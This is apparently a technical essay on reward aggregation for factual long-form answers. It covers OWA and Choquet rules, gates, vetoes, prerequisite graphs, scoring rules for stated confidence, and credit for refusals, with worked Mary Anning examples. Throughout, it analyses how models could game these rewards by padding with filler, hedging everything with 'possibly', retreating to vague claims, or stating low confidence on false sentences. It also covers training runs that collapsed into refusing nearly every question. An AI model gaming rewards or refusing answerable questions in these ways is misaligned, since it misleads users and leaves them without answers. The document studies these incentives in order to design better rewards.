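An intermediate rule can help by distinguishing between answers that contain errors. Duarte and Téllez's simplest setting is a mixture of the average and the minimum. An equal mixture scores a flawless answer 1 and any other answer half its precision. If every answer in a group contains an error, the minimum gives GRPO nothing to learn from, while the mixture gives the same advantages as the average, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of one half. But in such a group, the mixture also creates the same incentive to pad as the average.

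### When the scores are graded

If the verifier returns a score between 0 and 1 for each claim, an OWA can rank answers differently from the average. An answer with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 averages 0.7, and one with three scores of 0.65 averages 0.65. With weights from $r^2$, the first scores 0.57 and the second still scores 0.65. The rule therefore favours answers without a weak claim, and a model may be able to raise its lowest score by making that claim vaguer. A model also still has a reason to make only one safe claim, because the OWA is never above the average.

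This preference for even scores can be useful on a fixed list of graded criteria. Benabbou, Leroy and Lust (2023), in *RIGA*, point out that rules that weight scores by rank can select balanced compromises that no weighted sum would choose. Suppose three answers score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) for accuracy and completeness. If the weights add to 1, a weighted sum always gives the balanced answer 0.45 and at least one of the lopsided answers 0.5 or more. A rule that puts a weight of 1/4 on the better score and 3/4 on the worse one gives each lopsided answer 0.25 and the balanced answer 0.45.

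### Overlapping claims and the Choquet integral

Rank weights treat all claims alike, so they cannot recognise that "born in England" adds nothing to "born in Lyme Regis". The Choquet integral can, because it gives a weight to every subset of items as well as to each item. Let $\nu$ be this set of weights, with 0 for the empty set and 1 for the full list. After sorting the scores from lowest to highest and setting $s_{(0)} = 0$, the integral is

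$$C(s_1, \dots, s_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ s_{(i)} - s_{(i-1)} \right] \nu(N_i)$$

where $N_i$ contains the item in position $i$ and all those after it. With yes/no scores, this is simply the weight of the set of items that hold.

A rubric might give a weight of 0.5 to naming Lyme Regis alone, 0.3 to naming England alone, and 0.5 to naming both, so an answer that names the town gains nothing by also naming the country. *A Fuzzy-based Framework to Support Multicriteria Design of Mechatronic Systems* (2020) describes an interaction index for such pairs, which is negative when satisfying either item is enough and positive when both are necessary. An OWA is the special case of this weighting in which a subset's weight depends only on how many items it contains.

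The obstacle is the number of weights, which *Robust sustainable development assessment with composite indices aggregating interacting dimensions* (2018) gives as $2^n - 2$ for $n$ items. That is 62 weights for six items and more than a billion for thirty. A simpler version sets weights only for single items and pairs, which takes 465 values for thirty items. That might be feasible for a rubric that a grader writes once. But when the model writes new claims in every answer, a program would first have to detect which ones overlap, and it could then delete the duplicates instead of weighting them.

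### Gates and vetoes

No published training run appears to use a quantifier-based OWA over claims. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives a weighted sum as the general formula for rubric rewards. PURE's softened minimum comes close to an OWA, but its weights depend on each score's size as well as its rank. Most other alternatives limit how much a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another.

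A gate withholds the whole reward until the essential criteria hold. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used one to train Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that answers questions about images. They labelled each criterion essential or additional and calculated

$$R = m_{\text{content}} \cdot m_{\text{format}} \cdot \sum_k w_k s_k$$

The content gate, $m_{\text{content}}$, is 0 if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two or more, and 1 otherwise. The format gate is 0 if the answer repeats itself in a loop or mixes languages.

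Yu and colleagues compared this rubric reward with one that checked only the final answer. Before training, the model averaged 73.5 across 15 benchmarks. After training on each of three question sets, it averaged 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 with the final-answer reward, and 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 with the rubric reward. These gains don't show the effect of the gate alone, because the rubric reward also scored intermediate steps and rescaled the scores. No run in the main experiments used the same rubric without the gate.

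The rescaling also makes the gate depend on the other answers' scores. Suppose an answer scores 0.92 on each of two essential criteria, and the group's scores on both range from 0.90 to 1. If 0.90 is above the method's threshold, the rescaled scores run from 0.5 to 1, so the answer gets 0.6 on each criterion. These count as two partial passes, which make the reward zero. If every answer in the group had scored 0.92, the rescaled scores would all be 1 and the gate would stay open.

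Under a gate, a response that omits an essential item loses the whole score, which strongly discourages that kind of omission. Once the response meets the essential criteria, the additional ones form an ordinary weighted sum, so a model that cannot see the rubric still has a reason to add material that might meet them.

A veto cancels the reward when an answer contains a listed fault. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which also concerns questions about images, a confirmed pitfall removes the credit for both the final answer and the positive criteria. *CARE* (2026) adds vetoes as constraints against reward hacking. It multiplies the ordinary rubric reward by each constraint's yes/no score, so one violation reduces the total to zero.

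A veto gives the model something to lose by padding. If an answer expects a reward of $R$, a sentence that would raise it by $g$ but has a probability $q$ of triggering the veto is worth adding only if

$$(1-q)(R+g) > R, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad q < \frac{g}{R+g}$$

The sentence from the previous section has a 10% chance of meeting one of 25 criteria, so $g = 0.004$. If the answer's expected score is 0.6, a 0.7% risk of a veto is enough to make the sentence not worth adding. If the expected score is 0.2, the risk has to reach 2%. The veto is therefore a stronger deterrent for good answers, but it works only against faults that the grader listed. A longer answer also doesn't face more vetoes, whereas under the minimum each extra claim adds a check.

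*CARE* reports that similar vetoes worked in earlier methods, including Huang and colleagues' 2025 work on rubric anchors. Bessi (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, reports that Rubicon, the model from that work, gained 5.2 points on humanities benchmarks after training on about 5,000 samples. That figure measures the whole system, which drew on more than 10,000 rubrics, so it gives little evidence of the veto's own effect.

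### Prerequisite graphs

A gate makes every criterion depend on the essential ones, but often only some of them should. Credit for using evidence makes little sense if the facts are wrong, for example, while credit for a clear layout might still be fair. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, represent these relations as a graph in which each criterion can have prerequisites. If the judge gives criterion $i$ a score of $p_i$, their method, GEAR, replaces it with

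$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \left[ q_j + (1 - q_j)\, \lambda_{ji} \right]$$

where $j$ runs over the prerequisites of $i$, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives if $j$ fails. This share is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies at all. The reward is then the usual weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for using evidence but 0.3 for factual grounding, a strong prerequisite. The adjusted score for evidence is $0.9 \times (0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2)$, or about 0.40. A plain sum would count the full 0.9, and a hard gate would treat the prerequisite as failed and count 0.

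Lv and colleagues trained two models with GRPO under each rule, keeping the rubrics and the rest of the training the same. The table shows averages across medical, writing and legal benchmarks and three training runs.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates on the same graph | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

This is good evidence that the form of the rule matters, because hard gates used the same graph and still did worse than the sum. Lv and colleagues suggest that hard gates remove valid credit when the judge makes mistakes. The medical rubrics had almost as many prerequisite links as criteria, so one wrong verdict could remove a lot of credit. Softening doesn't always matter this much, since partial credit within ProRubric's groups made almost no difference.

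The graph itself also matters. On the medical benchmark, the score was 62.9 with the real graph, 56.7 with the weighted sum and 55.8 with a graph whose links were randomly rewired. But more than half of GEAR's gain may come from clearer criteria. Writing the prerequisites into the text of each criterion, while keeping the weighted sum, raised the average over both models from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR.

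People also preferred GEAR's answers to the weighted sum's in 72.9% of the pairs with a clear winner. They judged how well the answers fit the rubric and were not experts checking the facts. The main comparison doesn't report answer lengths, so it doesn't show whether the models padded less.

GEAR can also create an incentive to omit content. In one of Lv and colleagues' examples, a penalty for leaving out a medical caveat applies only if the answer gives clinical advice. A model can avoid the penalty by giving no advice, which may be the safer choice if the rubric awards few points for advice.

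### Limiting the effect of one score

Compensation can also go wrong because a judge gives more extreme scores on some criteria than on others. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues score a criterion by how much more likely the judge is to say "yes" than "no", on a logarithmic scale with no upper or lower limit. Their method splits all the scores in a group of answers into a low and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and moves any score outside the two medians to the nearer one before averaging.

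Suppose answer A meets two criteria out of three, with scores of 4, 4 and −5, and answer B meets only one, with scores of −4, −4 and 16. The raw average is 1 for A and 2.7 for B, so B ranks higher because one very confident verdict outweighs two ordinary ones. A ranks higher if we use the median, which is 4 for A and −4 for B, or if we clip scores to between −4 and 4 before averaging, which gives 1.3 for A and −1.3 for B.

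Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks with 31 or 32 criteria each and tested it on WritingBench, which scores answers from 10 to 100. The untrained model scored 43.3. Training on the average of raw scores raised this to 45.8, training on the average of the judge's probabilities raised it to 48.5, and training with clipping raised it to 52.2. Results differed little between three training runs. The training comparison did not include plain yes/no verdicts, which many rubric rewards use and which already cap each criterion's effect.

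Clipping removes the extra reward for making an already obvious strength more obvious. It does not make the rule stricter about failures, because the reward is still an average, so a model can still make up for failing a hard criterion by meeting many easy ones.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, limit high scores while leaving low ones free to lower the total. They apply this to whole properties of an answer, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each with its own learned reward model. If $r_i$ is the reward for property $i$ and $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ the reward of a reference answer, they use

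$$R = \sum_i \log \sigma\left(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that a judge would prefer the answer to the reference on that property. If the judgments are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the judge would prefer the answer on every property.

Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each property, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Adding the raw rewards gives the two answers the same total. With $\beta = 1$, the transform raises the odds of the balanced answer against the other by a factor of 1.8. Improving one property from 99% to 99.9% multiplies an answer's odds by about 10 under the raw reward but by only 1.01 after the transform, so the model gains little from further improving a property that already scores well.

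Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless, with different strengths of KL penalty. At every distance from the starting model, the transformed rewards improved both properties together more than the plain sum did. The plain sum usually led to a loss on one of them, and its results got worse when the model moved far from its starting point.

Those experiments used a fixed number of properties. If the same sum were applied to claims that the model chose to make, it would rank answers in the same order as a product of probabilities. The model would again do best by making one safe claim, or none if an empty answer scored zero.

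Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, use a statistical model from educational testing to estimate an answer's overall quality from the pattern of verdicts on individual criteria. In the standard form of that model, this amounts to a weighted sum that gives more weight to criteria that sharply separate good answers from poor ones. Their method scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than ordinary GRPO on the hardest medical and science criteria. It weakens the incentive to satisfy criteria that are only weakly related to quality, but a high score on one criterion can still make up for a low score on another.

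### How to test rank weights in training

A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same questions, each with a different reward: $\sqrt{r}$, $r$, $r^2$ or $r^4$, where $r$ is the answer's precision. Empty answers would score zero under all four rules. Since the rules spread rewards differently, researchers would need to compare policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, with several runs for each rule. They would also need to count supported, unsupported and filler claims separately.

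If the algebra is right, answers should have the most claims under $\sqrt{r}$ and the fewest under $r^4$. The difference should be clearest when answers are short or their errors tend to occur together, and should almost disappear for answers with dozens of independent claims. DPO would provide a control, because all four rules produce identical training data if the researchers use every pair of answers with unequal precision. Any difference between the resulting models would then be due to chance.

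## When does a reward pay for hedging?

Hedging raises the expected reward when the hedged version of a claim scores better than the plain one. That depends on the aggregation rule and on how the extractor and verifier handle the hedge. If every claim containing "possibly" counts as supported, a model can get a perfect score by adding "possibly" to everything. If the scorer compares stated probabilities with the facts, summing the scores encourages honest probabilities, but averaging them or taking the minimum can still give a higher reward for omitting the claim.

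### Four ways to hedge one date

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance to Mary Anning having died in 1847. Instead of stating the date plainly, it can:

- decline to answer ("I don't know when she died")
- add a qualifier ("She possibly died in 1847")
- retreat to a vaguer claim ("She died in the 1840s")
- state a probability ("There is a 60% chance that she died in 1847")

The table shows the expected reward for an answer that also gives her occupation, birthplace and year of birth, with the same probabilities as before (0.95, 0.9 and 0.8). We score a stated probability as $1-(c-y)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. A plain statement counts as 100% confidence, so it still scores 1 or 0. We assume the vaguer claim has a 95% chance of being right.

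| How the date enters the score | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a plain claim | 3.25 | 0.813 | 0.410 |
| Not at all, because the extractor drops it | 2.65 | 0.883 | 0.684 |
| As a supported claim, because of the hedge | 3.65 | 0.913 | 0.684 |
| As a 60% forecast | 3.41 | 0.853 | 0.520 |
| As the vaguer claim | 3.60 | 0.900 | 0.650 |

Some extractors may remove "possibly" and pass on just the date. The hedge then has no effect on the reward, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

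If the extractor drops the hedged date, the answer scores the same as one that never mentions her death. That score is lower than a plain statement's by 0.6 under the sum, but higher under the average and the minimum. A reader learns more from "possibly died in 1847" than from silence, and "I don't know when she died" at least shows that the date is missing. All three answers get the same reward, so it doesn't train the model to prefer the two more helpful ones.

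Counting hedged claims as supported is the most damaging choice. The highest-scoring answer then puts "possibly" in front of all six Anning claims, including the fellowship claim, which is probably false. It scores 6 under the sum and 1 under the other two rules. Verifiers that check only for contradictions are probably the most vulnerable to this problem, because evidence rarely contradicts a claim hedged with "possibly".

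The extractor treats the vaguer claim like any other. Because that claim is more likely to be right, it does better than the exact year under all three rules. "She died in the nineteenth century" would do better still, since none of the rules gives credit for being specific.

Stating the honest probability also scores higher than a plain statement under all three rules, but leaving the date out scores even higher under the average and the minimum. A hedge in words can score almost as well as a number. If the scorer treats "possibly" as 40%, the hedged date has an expected score of 0.72, compared with 0.76 for stating the honest 60% and 0.60 for the plain statement.

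### Penalties as confidence targets

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess because most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both errors and "I don't know" earn 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

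*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. Each question would state a target $t$, and the grader would give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-t/(1-t)$ for an error. This is a penalised sum with $L = t/(1-t)$, so its threshold, $L/(1+L)$, equals $t$, and the model should answer only if its confidence is above the target. A target of 50% needs a penalty of 1, and 90% needs 9. For 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.

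Exams have long used the same method, known as negative marking. Kalai and colleagues cite Indian entrance exams such as the JEE, and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. The penalty can be mild. On a question with five options, losing a quarter of a point for an error sets the threshold for answering at 20%, the chance that a blind guess is right, so a student who can rule out even one option still gains on average by guessing.

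An examiner can get the same effect without negative scores by giving credit for blanks. If the examiner adds $L$ to every score and divides by $1+L$, a correct answer scores 1, an error scores 0, and a blank scores $L/(1+L)$, which is the target.

Under a hidden penalty, a cautious model does best with one grader and a bold one with another. Stating the target in the question lets one model do best at every setting by adjusting how often it answers. Kalai and colleagues call this adjustment behavioural calibration, and an auditor can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different targets. They propose stated targets for tests and do not report training a model with them.

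The proposal is designed for questions with one answer. In a longer text, a confidence target works claim by claim only if the scores are added. Take the three Anning claims again, with a penalty of 1 and three ways of handling the year of death:

| Year of death | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 2.30 | **0.767** | **0.368** |
| "I don't know", scored as 0 | 2.30 | 0.575 | −0.316 |
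| Stated plainly, 60% likely | **2.50** | 0.625 | −0.179 |

The date has a 60% chance of being right, which is above the 50% target, but only the sum rewards including it. Under the average and the minimum, admitting ignorance is the worst option, even worse than guessing, because its score of zero goes into the list and lowers the result. A designer who uses either rule would do better to leave admissions out of the list, although an admission would then earn no more than saying nothing.

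Kalai and colleagues suggest counting an open-ended response with any falsehood as an error, which is the minimum rule. They add that considering degrees of error would be natural. With whole-answer grading, the target determines whether the model should answer at all, but if it does, the best answer is still the single safest claim.

### Proper scoring rules

A confidence target requires the model to either answer or decline, whereas a scoring rule for probabilities lets it report its confidence as a probability. Such a rule is proper if no other probability has a better expected score than the one the forecaster believes, and strictly proper if every other probability has a worse one.

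The quadratic score used above is strictly proper. If a claim has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $c$, the expected score is

$$1 - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2$$

The expected quadratic score has slope $2(p-c)$ with respect to the stated confidence $c$, where $p$ is the probability that the claim is right, so the expected score rises until $c=p$ and falls after that. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It gives $\log c$ if the claim is right and $\log(1-c)$ if it is wrong, so a confident error can receive an extremely large penalty.

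A linear score, $1-|c-y|$, isn't proper, though it looks just as reasonable. For a claim that is 60% likely to be true, the expected score is $0.4+0.2c$, which is highest when the forecast $c$ is 100%. The linear score therefore encourages overconfidence about any claim that is more likely than not.

When proper scores are added up, a model gets the highest expected reward by stating its true confidence in each claim, because each stated confidence affects only its own term in the sum. This holds even if the claims are not independent. It also holds for an average, as long as the list of claims is fixed.

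If the model chooses its own claims, stating its honest confidence in each one doesn't determine which ones it should make. The table gives the expected score of three claims about Anning when the model does so.

| Score | Occupation (0.95) | Year of death (0.6) | Fellowship (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1-(c-y)^2$ | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Logarithmic | −0.20 | −0.67 | −0.50 |
| $2cy-c^2$ | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

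The quadratic score rewards the model for writing more, because every claim adds to the total, whereas the logarithmic score rewards it for stopping, because every uncertain claim lowers the total. Under both scores, the fellowship claim also scores higher than the year of death, because the model is more confident that the fellowship is false than it is of the date. For the same reason, "There is a 1% chance that Anning was born in Peru" would score very well.

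The rule in the last row fixes this problem. It adds $y$ to the quadratic score and subtracts 1. Neither term depends on the stated confidence, so the rule is still strictly proper. A claim with probability $p$ now has an expected score of $p^2$, so a claim the model believes is false earns almost nothing, though true filler would still earn nearly a full point.

### How a minimum or a pass mark distorts confidence

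Suppose an answer contains two independent dates, each 70% likely to be right, and the scorer applies the quadratic score to each. The table compares three ways of stating confidence in the dates. The last two columns show the chance of passing if the reward is 1 for a total score at or above a pass mark and 0 otherwise.

| Stated confidences | Expected total | Expected minimum | Pass mark 1.5 | Pass mark 1.6 |
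|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% (honest) | **1.58** | 0.706 | 49% | 49% |
| 50% and 50% | 1.50 | **0.750** | **100%** | 0% |
| 100% and 50% | 1.45 | 0.525 | 70% | **70%** |

When the scores for the two dates are added, honest forecasts give the best total on average. When only the lower score counts, forecasting 50% for both dates is better, because each then scores 0.75 whether the date is right or wrong. Those forecasts also guarantee a pass if the total must reach 1.5. If the pass mark is raised to 1.6, it is better to exaggerate confidence in one date and forecast 50% for the other.

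Taking the minimum distorts confidence more as answers get longer. If every claim is given the same confidence $c$, and $c$ is at least 50%, the lowest score is $1-(1-c)^2$ when every claim is right and $1-c^2$ otherwise. This scores $c$ as a forecast of whether the whole answer is free of error. With two independent claims that are each 90% likely, the model maximizes its expected score by giving each a confidence of 81%. With ten, the chance that all are right is only 35%, and the best confidence is 50% for each.

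Pass marks occur in practice. FactAlign, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, labels an answer as desirable if its factuality score exceeds the model's average. It scores plain claims rather than forecasts, but adding stated probabilities would create the incentives in the table.

### When a hedge helps the reader

A hedge is useful if it tells the reader which claims to rely on. Suppose a model makes ten claims that are each 90% likely to be true and ten that are each 50% likely. If it assigns those probabilities to the claims, the reader knows which ones to check. Assigning 70% to all twenty would match the share that are true on average, but the reader couldn't tell which claims were more doubtful.

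Both models are well calibrated, meaning that their claims are right as often as their stated confidence implies, so both get a perfect result on a calibration test. But their quadratic scores differ, averaging 0.83 for the informative forecasts and 0.79 for the uniform ones.

Vagueness needs a different test, because a vague claim may be all the model knows. "Sometime in autumn" is a helpful answer about a birthday if the model doesn't know the day. An evaluator can ask for the exact date afterwards. If the model usually gets it right, it was being vague to protect its score. The earlier experiment that required a Binary RAR model to guess used the same idea.

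### Training models to state their confidence

An early attempt to train hedging in long answers scored the reader's forecast instead of the model's claims. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) first sampled many paragraphs from Llama 2 7B on each topic. Another model summarised them, stating its confidence in each claim based on how often the claim appeared. For example, if 90% of the samples named one band and 5% another, the summary reported both, with confidence in each that matched its frequency. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on these summaries.

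They then used reinforcement learning. A simulated reader saw the new paragraph and a related trivia question, and assigned a probability to each possible answer. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, with a penalty if the probabilities didn't add up to 1.

This reward discourages vagueness. If the question is when Anning died, a reader told "60% likely 1847" can put 60% on that year, while a reader told only "in the 1840s" would have to spread the probability over ten years, leaving less than 10% for 1847. Each paragraph gets one score for one question, so there are no claim scores to combine, and extra claims help only if they are relevant to the question.

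Band and colleagues found, with both human and simulated readers, that the trained model was much better calibrated than one trained only to be correct, and at least as accurate. Calibration also improved on scientific questions unlike those used in training.

Vagueness reappeared in the biographies, where the researchers checked individual claims. The model that had only learned from the summaries was more accurate than the one trained for correctness, which surprised them. They attribute this to a higher share of less precise claims that still counted as correct. The fully trained model also hedged in both ways in a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne. The text described as "certain" the vague claim that he had a profound impact on Formula 1, and it expressed uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland, when he was actually born in South Africa.

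In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A fact-checking model rated the accuracy of each sentence on the same scale, and they based the reward on the average logarithmic score. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on WildHallu, a set of questions about people and things that users had mentioned to chatbots, and also tested it on biographies.

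| Model | Calibration error, WildHallu | Rank correlation | Calibration error, biographies | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, prompted for confidence | 6.0 | 0.09 | 24.1 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuned on rated answers | 15.1 | 0.59 | 26.1 | 0.59 |
| GRPO | 8.2 | 0.63 | 11.1 | 0.69 |
| DPO | 5.4 | 0.62 | 6.1 | 0.67 |

The rank correlation measures whether more confident sentences are more accurate. On WildHallu, the untrained model had a lower calibration error than the GRPO model, but its confidences were almost no help in deciding which sentences to trust. Reinforcement learning and DPO both produced hedges that readers could use.

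The DPO result suggests that confidence training does not have to affect content. The two responses in each pair contained the same sentences, one with the fact-checker's ratings and the other with random wrong ones. The training therefore did not reward adding claims, omitting them or making them vaguer, and the resulting confidences were about as informative as those from GRPO.

GRPO apparently didn't change the content, although it could have. Answers averaged 131 words, compared with 134 for the untrained model, and their accuracy was almost the same. But the reward gives the model some reason to prefer obviously false sentences to doubtful ones, as the score table showed. In one answer, the DPO model wrote that doctors treat stiff person syndrome, an autoimmune disease, with antibiotics, and gave the sentence a confidence of 2. Although the confidence was suitably low, most readers would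 be better off without the sentence.

Zhang and colleagues also compared reward formulas on fixed answers, where the model only had to add confidences. Calibration error was 2.5 with the logarithmic reward, 8.7 with a quadratic one and 10.8 with a linear one. The logarithmic reward's heavier penalty for confident errors is a better explanation for its lower error than the one they give, that it is a proper score, because the quadratic score is proper too. The linear reward may have done less damage than expected from the algebra because the fact-checker used an 11-point scale. With graded ratings, the best forecast under a linear score is the median rating, which need not be 0 or 10.

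Their published code departs slightly from a proper score. It raises the rescaled logarithmic score to the power 1.5, which rewards a little overconfidence. Under that formula, with yes/no verdicts, the best stated confidence for a claim that is 70% likely to be true is about 72%, and both figures round to 7 on the model's scale. The code also adds a small bonus for accurate sentences, whatever their stated confidence.

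### Labelling doubt and then leaving it out

Luo and colleagues trained models to express doubt while reasoning and act on it in the answer. They used VeriScore to check each reasoning step and labelled the step reliable if the share of its claims that were supported reached a threshold. GPT-5 then rewrote the original answer, removing or softening anything based on unreliable steps. They fine-tuned the models on about 5,000 of these examples, so no reward was involved and the threshold was built into the training data.

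The table shows average F1 over the five sets of questions used in the earlier comparison with Binary RAR. The abstention baseline trains a model to refuse when it is likely to be wrong.

| Model | Before | Abstention | Labelled reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 37.9 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 44.2 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 71.8 |

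Labelled reasoning also beat both reinforcement-learning baselines on all four models. Refusing a whole question scores badly on this measure because it discards the claims the model would have got right. Removing the labels while keeping the rewritten answers lowered Llama's score on biographies from 61.1 to 55.7.

Marking unreliable steps as reliable also made the model's answers longer, and marking reliable steps as unreliable made them shorter. After further training on guidance from a larger model, the Qwen3-8B model's answers were 63% shorter than the original model's.

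For the reader, this is mostly omission. The labels stay in the reasoning, so a reader who sees only the answer can't tell what the model left out or why. F1 also gives no extra credit for supported claims beyond the expected number, so it can rise even if the model drops correct details past that point.

### Credit for refusing

KnowRL and FAITH, two of the methods in the October 2026 reproduction, reward refusals directly. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct short answer, −1 for an error and 1 for a refusal. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, an attempt earns $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$ on average, so refusing earns more when $p$ is below two-thirds. KnowRL also gives partial credit for accurate reasoning behind a wrong answer, which lowers this threshold to 60% if the credit is half a point, for example.

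Amatya and colleagues trained KnowRL several times and recorded how often the model refused. The method normally begins with fine-tuning on examples. The learning rate in the released code is ten times higher than the one in the paper.

| Fine-tuned first? | Settings | Refusals, first fifth of training | Refusals, last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Paper | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| No | Paper | 7.2% | 96.8% |
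| Yes | Released code | 0.9% | 98.4% |
| No | Released code | 65.2% | 100.0% |

The collapse into refusals follows from the reward, because refusing most questions is the best policy for a model that is less than two-thirds sure of most answers. In the run that didn't collapse, the average reward was about −0.64. The model could have done better by refusing everything, since a refusal earns at least 0 even with the maximum penalty for bad formatting. It probably sampled too few refusals for GRPO to reinforce them, so this run is weak evidence about whether the reward is well designed.

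Amatya and colleagues also tested the released KnowRL model on 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. It scored 5.71%, up from 2.00% for the model it started from, which matches the published improvement. But the score leaves out refusals, which rose from 10.2% to 93.0% of the questions, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. The KnowRL model attempted only 35 questions, so one more correct answer would have added almost three points to its score.

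The refusals may still have helped users. The counts imply that wrong answers fell from 440 to 33, or about 58 fewer wrong answers for each correct answer lost. A model that gets 2% of its attempts right should refuse most of the time. The published score doesn't measure the errors avoided or the correct answers lost.

The model in the FAITH reproduction had the opposite problem and almost never refused to answer. FAITH samples several answers to a question, uses their consistency to estimate whether the model can answer correctly, and adds the estimate to the prompt. The reward ranges from −2 to 2 and favours refusing when the model can't answer correctly. The estimate classed 17% to 56% of the questions as "unknown", depending on the test set. It was informative, since the model answered "known" questions correctly more than twice as often as "unknown" ones. But the fine-tuning data consisted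 of short correct answers, so the model may never have produced a refusal for the reward to reinforce. The reproduction's reinforcement learning also used only 10,000 of the 93,904 training prompts.

The common comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows how much the treatment of refusals can change a ranking. The table covers 1,000 SimpleQA questions. Its last column is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%.

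| Model | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 81.2% | 15.4% | −12.0 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 11.7% | −8.5 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 14.6% | −11.4 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 53.4% | −48.2 |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 95.1% | −90.2 |

FactGRPO and FAITH give the most correct answers but rank last once errors count against them. FLAME, which gives no credit for refusals, has the best result in the last column. KnowRL barely differs from the untrained model. FactGRPO's refusal rate had fallen to 41.6% after fine-tuning on its most precise answers, before it trained on any reward.

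## Which extra terms restore completeness without paying for padding?

A reward that counts supported claims up to a target encourages a model to make more than one safe claim, but it rewards true filler as much as a needed detail. A checklist of expected facts rewards the detail more than the filler, as long as the detail is on the list. Other terms exclude repeated, trivial or copied material from the score. This reduces the reward for padding, but most of these terms do not increase the penalty for omitting a fact.

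### Counting claims up to a target

The released code for FActScore multiplies precision by a penalty for short answers. If an answer has $n$ claims, $S$ of them supported, and $n$ is no higher than a target $\gamma$, the score is

$$\frac{S}{n}\, e^{\,1-\gamma/n}$$

Answers with more claims than the target are scored on precision alone. With the default target of 10, one correct claim scores 0.0001, five correct claims score 0.37 and ten score 1.

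The penalty depends on the total number of claims, including false ones. When an answer has fewer claims than the target, adding even a claim that is certain to be false raises the score. An answer with four supported claims out of five scores 0.29, and adding a false claim raises this to 0.34. This does little harm when researchers compare finished models whose biographies all have more than ten claims. As a training reward, it would encourage a model to pad short answers with invented claims.

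F1@K, which Wei and colleagues introduced together with SAFE, counts only supported claims towards the target. It assumes that the reader wants $K$ supported claims and defines recall as $S/K$, with a maximum of 1. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low. As long as $S$ is no higher than $K$, it simplifies to

$$\text{F1@}K = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{S}{n} \cdot \frac{S}{K}}{\frac{S}{n} + \frac{S}{K}} = \frac{2S}{n+K}$$

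If $S$ is the expected number of supported claims, adding a claim with probability $p$ raises the expected score when

$$\frac{2(S+p)}{n+1+K} > \frac{2S}{n+K}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{S}{n+K}$$

The right-hand side is half the current score, so below the target, the inclusion threshold never exceeds 50%. Apart from the factor of 2, the score is the smoothed precision of Chen and colleagues with $K$ in place of 1.

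The table applies both repairs to the six Mary Anning claims, with a target of five.

| Number of claims | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | **0.950** | 0.925 | 0.883 | 0.813 | 0.730 | 0.642 |
| Average with length penalty, $\gamma = 5$ | 0.017 | 0.206 | 0.454 | 0.633 | **0.730** | 0.642 |
| F1@5 | 0.317 | 0.529 | 0.663 | 0.722 | **0.730** | 0.697 |

The best answer now has five claims. It includes the plesiosaur, at 0.4, and leaves out the fellowship, at 0.2. (The formula gives 0.700 for six claims, but recall can't exceed 1 when the verifier supports all six.)

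Once an answer has more than $K$ supported claims, recall stays at 1 and the score rises only with precision. The threshold then jumps back to roughly the answer's precision. $K$ therefore sets the point at which a model should start leaving out doubtful claims.

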